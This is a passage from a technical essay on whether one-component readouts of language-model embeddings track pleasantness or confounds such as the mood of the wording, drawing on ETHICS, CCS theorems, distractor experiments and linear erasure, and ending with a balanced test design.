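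### Answers hidden in the order of a pair

ETHICS lists the more pleasant scenario first in each pair. Without the shuffling described earlier, a tester using paired mode could report 100% accuracy even if the property had largely disappeared from the direction being tested, because the threshold alone would produce that score.

A shuffle that only partly fails is harder to notice. If it leaves the pleasant scenario first in 60% of pairs, always answering "the first" scores 60%. Including every pair in both orders balances the labels perfectly but creates another risk. If S–T is in the training set and T–S is in the test set, a readout with many weights has already been fitted to the same example with its sign reversed.

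Two quick checks detect most cases where the readout itself produces the result. A readout that receives no embeddings and fits only a threshold should score about 50% on the test set. Swapping the two scenarios in every test pair should reverse every answer. If some answers stay the same, the readout is responding to the scenarios' positions.

### A protocol that needs only the API

The tester pays for the embeddings once. Every step after step 3 uses the stored vectors, so a thousand repetitions add no API fees.

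1. Before requesting any embeddings, write down one main setting: the model, template, mode and number of components. Treat all other settings as secondary.
2. Put each group of related scenarios entirely in training or entirely in testing. Decide the order within each pair by a coin toss that ignores the label, and keep only one order of each pair.
3. Embed every text and save the vectors with the model name and date.
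4. Fit the one-component readout as described earlier, using only the training pairs, but fix the threshold at zero.
5. Run the threshold-only check and the swap check. Stop and find the error if either fails.
6. Score a thousand random directions, with the sign of each fitted on the training pairs. Record the share that match or beat the first component.
7. Repeat the test with 10, 50 and 300 components and with the full embedding. At each size, run the control task with random word values and compute the online code length.
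8. For readouts with more than one component, shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice between settings. If the shuffled runs don't average about 50% on the test pairs, look for a leak.
9. Put the averaged random word vectors through the same readouts, to see how far word identity alone can take them.
10. Score the main setting on the test pairs once. Calculate its margin of error by resampling whole groups of scenarios, since related pairs tend to be right or wrong together, and publish the results for every setting alongside it.

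## Is the readout tracking the property or something that goes with it?

Held-out pairs, control tasks and random directions can show that a score comes from the embeddings, but not which feature of the texts produced it. Unpleasant scenarios tend to contain words like "hurt" and pleasant ones words like "soft", so a readout that followed only the mood of the wording would match people's judgments most of the time. A held-out test can't detect this confound, because the test pairs have the same link between mood and pleasantness.

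### A test set made from other models' mistakes

ETHICS Utilitarianism has a second test set, the Hard Test set, which should make such shortcuts less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues built it by adversarial filtering. They trained two small models, distil-BERT and distil-RoBERTa, on 80% of the candidate pairs and measured how badly each did on the other 20%. They repeated this five times with different splits, which gave every pair a difficulty score. They put the hardest pairs in the Hard Test set and drew the normal test set from the rest.

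| Model | Normal test | Hard Test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 67.9% | 42.6% | 25.3 |
| BERT-base | 73.4% | 44.9% | 28.5 |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% | 25.5 |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples | 73.7% | 64.8% | 8.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% | 16.6 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% | 14.5 |

The word-averaging model replaces each word with a fixed vector of 100 numbers, averages these vectors, and learns from the labels how to weight the result. It ignores word order, yet on the normal test it scores within seven points of BERT-large. On the Hard Test, BERT-large does no better than chance (the standard error is about 0.8 points). Word averaging scores well below 50%, so the words that usually indicate the pleasant scenario must often indicate the wrong one in these pairs.

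The near-tie between ada-002 and BERT-large on the normal test is weak evidence that ada-002 represents pleasantness itself, because BERT-large may have gotten much of its score from the usual verbal cues.

The Hard Test probably makes BERT-large look worse than it is, though. Distil-BERT is a compressed version of BERT, so the two are likely to get the same pairs wrong. The filter also tends to collect pairs with wrong or debatable labels, because such a pair counts as difficult even when the model ranks it sensibly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an extra round of checking by workers only for the normal test set.

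GPT-3 scored only 8.9 points lower on the Hard Test than on the regular test. It had not trained on ETHICS, so it had little chance to learn the dataset's shortcuts. A one-component readout also learns almost nothing from the labels, so it might hold up equally well, unless its direction already tracks the mood of the wording. Freire and colleagues could have checked this by scoring ada-002 on the Hard Test for about 3 cents.

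### Pleasant events in gloomy words

In some ETHICS pairs, the events differ but the wording is nearly the same. In one pair, the narrator eats either an apple or a Tide pod (a capsule of laundry detergent) because it looked tasty and sweet, but it was sour. The two sentences have nearly the same mood, so a reader needs to know what detergent does to a person to rank them. Nobody has published a count of such pairs.

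A small model shows why it matters. For each pair, let *P* be +1 if the first event is the more pleasant one and −1 otherwise, and let *S* be +1 if the first scenario has the more cheerful wording and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the readout's score for the pair is

φ = α*P* + β*S* + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. In aligned pairs, where the more pleasant event also has the more cheerful wording, and in crossed pairs, where it has the gloomier wording, the accuracies are

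aligned: Φ(α + β)

crossed: Φ(α − β).

Suppose 75% of pairs are aligned, and the readout gets 85% of those right but only 40% of the crossed ones. Its overall accuracy is 73.75%, almost exactly ada-002's score. Solving the two equations gives α ≈ 0.39 and β ≈ 0.64, so this readout responds more to wording than to pleasantness. A readout with α = 0.64 and β = 0, which doesn't respond to wording at all, would also score about 74% on an ordinary test set. The two can be distinguished by their accuracy on crossed pairs, which is 40% for the first and about 74% for the second.

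### Alice's opinion

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration of a readout following the wrong feature. For each film review, the researchers made one text ending in "positive" and one ending in "negative", subtracted one text's activations from the other's, and ran PCA on the differences. On the language model Chinchilla-70B, the first component showed quite accurately whether the reviewer liked the film.

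They then added a sentence to each text giving Alice's opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The first component now followed Alice's opinion and classified the review poorly. CCS and a clustering method did the same.

Both texts in a pair contain the same opinion, so subtraction should cancel it, but the match between the opinion and the last word remains. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the text ending in "positive" agrees with her and its partner doesn't. If she thinks it is negative, the reverse is true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction may track only whether the opinion word matches the last word, so the result doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs.

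Added text can mislead PCA even when it expresses no opinion. When the researchers ended each pair of texts with "Banana" or "Shed", again at random, PCA identified the added word but did no better than chance on the reviews. On a dataset about the topics of short texts, the added words didn't mislead PCA. The right answer lay along the first component and the added word along the second. Both results fit the earlier derivation, in which PCA picks the direction with the most variance.

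The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice's opinion had to appear about five times to produce a similarly clear result. A logistic regression trained with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the reviews was still there. However, the researchers reported its accuracy on the training data, which tends to overstate how well a readout with that many weights works.

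### Any feature can satisfy CCS

Burns and colleagues had argued that CCS would find truth because few other features behave so consistently under negation. Farquhar and colleagues proved that consistency can't single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature *h* of a question *q*, such as whether the text ends in "Banana", and write it as 1 or 0. Let the readout give

*p*(*x*⁺) = *h*(*q*) and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*(*q*).

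Both CCS penalties are then zero:

consistency = [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0

confidence = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0.

The readout predicts the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), which is *h*. A readout that perfectly detects bananas therefore scores as well as one that perfectly detects truth.

A second theorem covers imperfect readouts. One can change any readout's answers to any other set without changing the penalty, by replacing *p* with 1 − *p* on the questions where the two sets differ. For instance, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency penalty stays at 0.01. The theorem requires a small correction to the confidence penalty, which originally checks for values near 0 but not near 1.

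The proofs show that such readouts exist, but they don't show that a linear readout can express them or that training will find them. A linear readout on real activations can compute only some features. Still, the theorems remove the main reason to expect CCS to find truth rather than another feature.

### What carries over to embeddings

PCA doesn't use the CCS penalties, so the theorems don't apply to it directly, but nothing about PCA makes it more likely than CCS to pick out the intended property.

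It is less certain whether the experiments carry over to output embeddings. For Chinchilla, the researchers read the activation in layer 30 of 80 at the last token, which was close to the words they had inserted. An embedding that averages over all the tokens might give less weight to a short remark about Alice. The T5 experiments used the output of the model's encoder, which is more like an output embedding, and mostly showed the same pattern. Nobody seems to have tried this with a commercial embedding service.

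Another difference is that Farquhar and colleagues wanted to find out what a model knows when people can't supply the answers, whereas people can judge pleasantness themselves. If ada-002's first component had followed something as random as Alice's opinion, it would have matched the human rankings about half the time, and Freire and colleagues would have noticed. They should worry instead about features that usually agree with pleasantness.

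In one experiment, a character named Alice sorts texts by topic and gets them right unless the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Her answers therefore match the true ones on some texts but not others. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS readouts, which differed only in their random starting points, gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. PCA remained accurate, which is mildly encouraging for one-component readouts, although a plot of the activations showed that companies formed separate clusters.

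Later researchers have mostly responded with better diagnostics. The eigenvalue method described earlier can reveal that the statements in the pairs differ in more than one property, but not which property the tester wanted. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) built matched pairs of harmful and safe statements and applied CCS to activations from 16 models. In one of their datasets, the statements in a pair differ by the word "not". They balanced the word well between the two classes, with "not" appearing in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones. Labeling statements harmful if they contain "not" and safe otherwise would be right only about 53% of the time.

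Sadiekh and colleagues' control replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which keeps the shape of the sentence but removes the negation. In large models, this changed their two measures of consistency by 0.27 and 0.32 on average, while switching between negated and reworded pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. The readouts therefore seem to respond to negation and not just to an extra word. But they included only models that reached an accuracy of at least 62.5% in at least one group of layers, so the evidence covers only models in which the method already worked to some extent.

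### The texts help to choose the direction

The result of a PCA depends on the tester's choice of inputs, as the moral direction in Sentence-BERT shows. Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs from those that an earlier embedding-based method had scored as most positive and most negative, then added some neutral ones. The first component explained 25.64% of the variance for these verbs. To check their choice, they repeated the analysis with random sets of verbs, and the average fell to 14.73%. The standard deviation across the random sets was only 0.58 points, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

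Choosing only verbs with extreme moral values can triple the property's contribution to the variance of the embeddings without any change to the model. If a text has moral value *v* between −1 and 1, and the model adds *v***μ** to its embedding, the property contributes Var(*v*)|**μ**|² to the variance. Var(*v*) is 1/3 when the values are spread evenly over the range, and 1 when half are −1 and half are 1.

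The scores still matched human answers about phrases left out of the PCA, so the moral direction isn't an illusion. But the finding that the first component is moral approval depends on both Sentence-BERT and the list of verbs. The ada-002 result likewise depends on both the model and ETHICS, whose scenarios people wrote to differ in pleasantness. A tester could measure this dependence by adding more and more ordinary sentences, from recipes or news reports, and recording when the first component stops ranking the scenarios correctly.

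### How far does the 2026 critique go?

Abdelhalim and colleagues go further and argue that predicting a property from embeddings isn't evidence that the embeddings encode it. The previously mentioned drop from 0.74 to 0.30 with shuffled ratings comes from Binder, one of their three datasets. The other two contain people's descriptions of words. The researchers also predicted each dataset from itself to find the method's highest possible score.

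| Dataset | Real data | Shuffled data | Random numbers | Real data predicted from itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, 541 words | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Buchanan, 4,436 words | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Binder, 535 words | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The first two rows use F1, a measure of how well the predicted descriptions match the real ones, and the third uses a correlation.

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' table, the scores for shuffled data are only 33% to 41% of those for real data, which contradicts their claim that shuffled data reached "nearly the same scores". They are right that a score of 0.25 on the McRae data is hard to interpret without knowing that 0.10 is possible without any meaning and that the maximum is 0.27, but they haven't shown that the embeddings contribute nothing.

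In another experiment, they replaced each word's category with a random one, so a dog might be described as a kind of furniture. The McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as a sign that the method is insensitive to meaning, but they left all the other descriptions in place. If categories are a small part of what people list about a dog, we would expect a small drop.

They also replaced the Binder ratings with differences in the number of letters, and report that the predictions still correlated highly with these values. This is the most useful result for someone testing pleasantness. The embeddings may contain information about word length, perhaps because common words tend to be short. The prediction would then be genuine, but it would not be evidence that the embeddings represent meaning.

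The critique applies only partly to the wellbeing test. It concerns single words and regressions that fit many weights, while the wellbeing test uses a one-component readout on scenario pairs, which fits almost nothing and has a clear baseline of 50%. The lesson about word length applies fully, because a property that merely accompanies pleasantness can also be easy to read from an embedding.

### Checks for a named confound

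The simplest precaution is to run quick text-only baselines on the same pairs, such as counting words, adding up scores from a list of positive and negative words, or averaging word vectors. Comparing overall accuracies isn't enough. Word averaging gets 67.9% of the normal test right and ada-002 gets 73.9%, but those totals are consistent with ada-002 getting anywhere from 19% to 100% of the pairs that word averaging gets wrong. The tester should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs on which the baseline fails. Even high accuracy on those pairs rules out only the cues that the baseline can use.

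Matched pairs can hold the wording fixed. In the strictest version, both texts contain exactly the same words in a different order:

- "The doctor told me it was harmless, not dangerous."
- "The doctor told me it was dangerous, not harmless."

These two texts have the same average of fixed word vectors, so word averaging can't rank them. An embedding model that ranks many such pairs correctly must be combining the words in some other way. Failure would be harder to interpret, because embeddings often handle negation badly whether or not they represent pleasantness. Such pairs are also hard to write naturally.

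An author who matches scenarios can control only for the differences they notice. Hendrycks and colleagues found a scenario in which changing a woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability of wrongdoing assigned by a fine-tuned BERT model from 55% to 46%, and they couldn't explain why. If the pleasant scenarios in a collection happened to favour certain names, few people would think to check for that.

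Testing the readout on new texts helps rule out confounds specific to one dataset. A direction fitted on ETHICS should still work on scenarios by different writers, in the third person, or in another language if the model is multilingual. A readout that relies on quirks of ETHICS, such as certain names, is unlikely to work on these texts. One that relies on the mood of the wording probably would, because cheerful words go with pleasant events almost everywhere, and a multilingual model is likely to place "wonderful" near its translation. Success on product reviews would be especially weak evidence for the same reason. Transfer is most informative when the confound and the property don't occur together in the new texts.

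A tester can also build a rival readout for each confound. For mood, they can embed a few hundred cheerful and gloomy sentences in which nothing pleasant or unpleasant happens. The difference between the mean embeddings of the two groups is enough to give a mood direction. If that direction ranks the ETHICS pairs as well as the first component does, and makes the same mistakes, the case that the component tracks pleasantness is weak. If it does much worse, mood is unlikely to be the whole explanation. This method only tests for confounds the tester has identified.

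### Erasing a confound

Instead of comparing the readout with a rival, the tester can remove the confound from the embeddings and see what remains. Let **d** be the difference between the embeddings in a pair, shifted to average zero, and let *S* be the mood label from before, balanced so that it averages zero too. The vector

**c** = Cov(**d**, *S*)

shows how each coordinate rises and falls with mood. Linear erasure scales **c** to length one and deletes it from every difference, with the same formula as in the earlier test of search rankings. The covariance between the result and *S* is **c** − **c** = 0. On these pairs, no linear readout fitted by least squares can now predict mood better than a constant guess. Deleting the weights of a fitted mood readout doesn't guarantee this, because other coordinates may still vary with mood. A refinement of the method takes the correlations between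 coordinates into account and so changes the embeddings as little as possible.

Erasure can easily remove too much. Suppose that

**d** = *P***μ** + *S***ν** + noise,

where **μ** is the effect of pleasantness and **ν** the effect of mood, and that *P* and *S* have a correlation of *r*. If *P* is balanced as well, then

**c** = *r***μ** + **ν**.

If the model represents pleasantness but not mood, **ν** is zero and **c** points along **μ**. Erasing "mood" then deletes pleasantness completely, so accuracy falls to 50% and the tester wrongly concludes that the readout was tracking mood.

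The solution is to estimate **c** on pairs in which pleasantness and mood are unrelated. Then *r* is zero and **c** equals **ν**.

| What the embeddings contain | After erasure with ordinary pairs | After erasure with balanced pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness only | Chance | No loss |
| Mood only | Chance | Chance |
| Both, in perpendicular directions | Some of the pleasantness signal remains | All of the pleasantness signal remains |
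| Both, in the same direction | Chance | Chance |

With ordinary pairs, only a result above chance is informative. Balanced pairs make a failure more informative too, but they can't distinguish a model that represents mood alone from one that uses a single direction for both. Linear erasure leaves information that only a nonlinear readout could find, though this matters less if every readout in the test is linear.

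### A worked design for pleasantness

The central part of this design is a set of balanced texts. Writers take an everyday situation and produce four short versions of it, so that pleasantness and mood vary independently:

| | Cheerful wording | Gloomy wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant for the narrator** | My lovely new toothbrush felt wonderfully soft. | I was dreading the new toothbrush, but the awful pain in my gums was gone. |
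| **Unpleasant for the narrator** | I was so excited about my lovely new toothbrush, but it made my gums bleed. | The horrible new toothbrush hurt my gums. |

One group of people ranks the versions by how pleasant the situation is for the narrator. A separate group rates only the mood of the wording, or the tester scores it with a published word list. Before requesting any embeddings, the tester drops or rewrites situations where either measure doesn't come out as intended.

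A thousand situations give 4,000 texts, which would cost a little over 1 cent to embed with ada-002. Writing and rating them will cost far more. The tester fits the one-component readout on the ETHICS training pairs, as before, and doesn't adjust it afterwards. The tester then uses half of the new situations to estimate **c** and the other half for testing. The test half gives 500 aligned pairs, which compare the top-left version with the bottom-right one, and 500 crossed pairs, which compare the top-right version with the bottom-left one.

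The same readout then goes through several sets of texts:

| Texts | If the readout follows pleasantness | If it follows the mood of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned pairs | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Crossed pairs | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Same words in a different order | Above 50%, if the model handles the word order | About 50% |
| ETHICS Hard Test | Probably above 50% | Probably near or below 50% |
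| Crossed pairs after erasing mood | Little change | Rises to about 50% |

The crossed pairs should count most, because the two explanations predict opposite results on them. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 points, which is small enough near 50% to estimate α − β to within about 0.11 either way. The invented readout from earlier would score 85% on aligned pairs and 40% on crossed ones. After erasure with the balanced texts, it should score about 65% on both if the two directions are perpendicular. That result would confirm that the readout contained a real but modest signal for pleasantness.

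A version of the Alice experiment is worth adding. The tester appends "A friend called this pleasant" or "A friend called this unpleasant" to each scenario by coin toss and compares how far the score moves with the usual gap between partners. Refitting PCA on these texts would repeat Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, and the first component might well track the friend's opinion. Keeping the direction fixed is more relevant to someone who plans to use the readout, because it shows whether a writer could raise a painful scenario's score just by calling it pleasant.

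The tester should repeat the crossed pairs in the third person and, for a multilingual model, in translation. For other suspected confounds, such as text length or how serious the event is, it is usually enough to compare pairs in which the confound favours the pleasant scenario with pairs in which it favours the unpleasant one. The equations for α and β work in the same way.

Both α and β will probably be above zero, and the tester should publish both numbers with their margins of error. If accuracy is near 50% on crossed pairs but high on aligned pairs, the readout responds about equally to what happened and to how the narrator described it. In that case, "good versus bad" is a more accurate name for the direction than "pleasantness".
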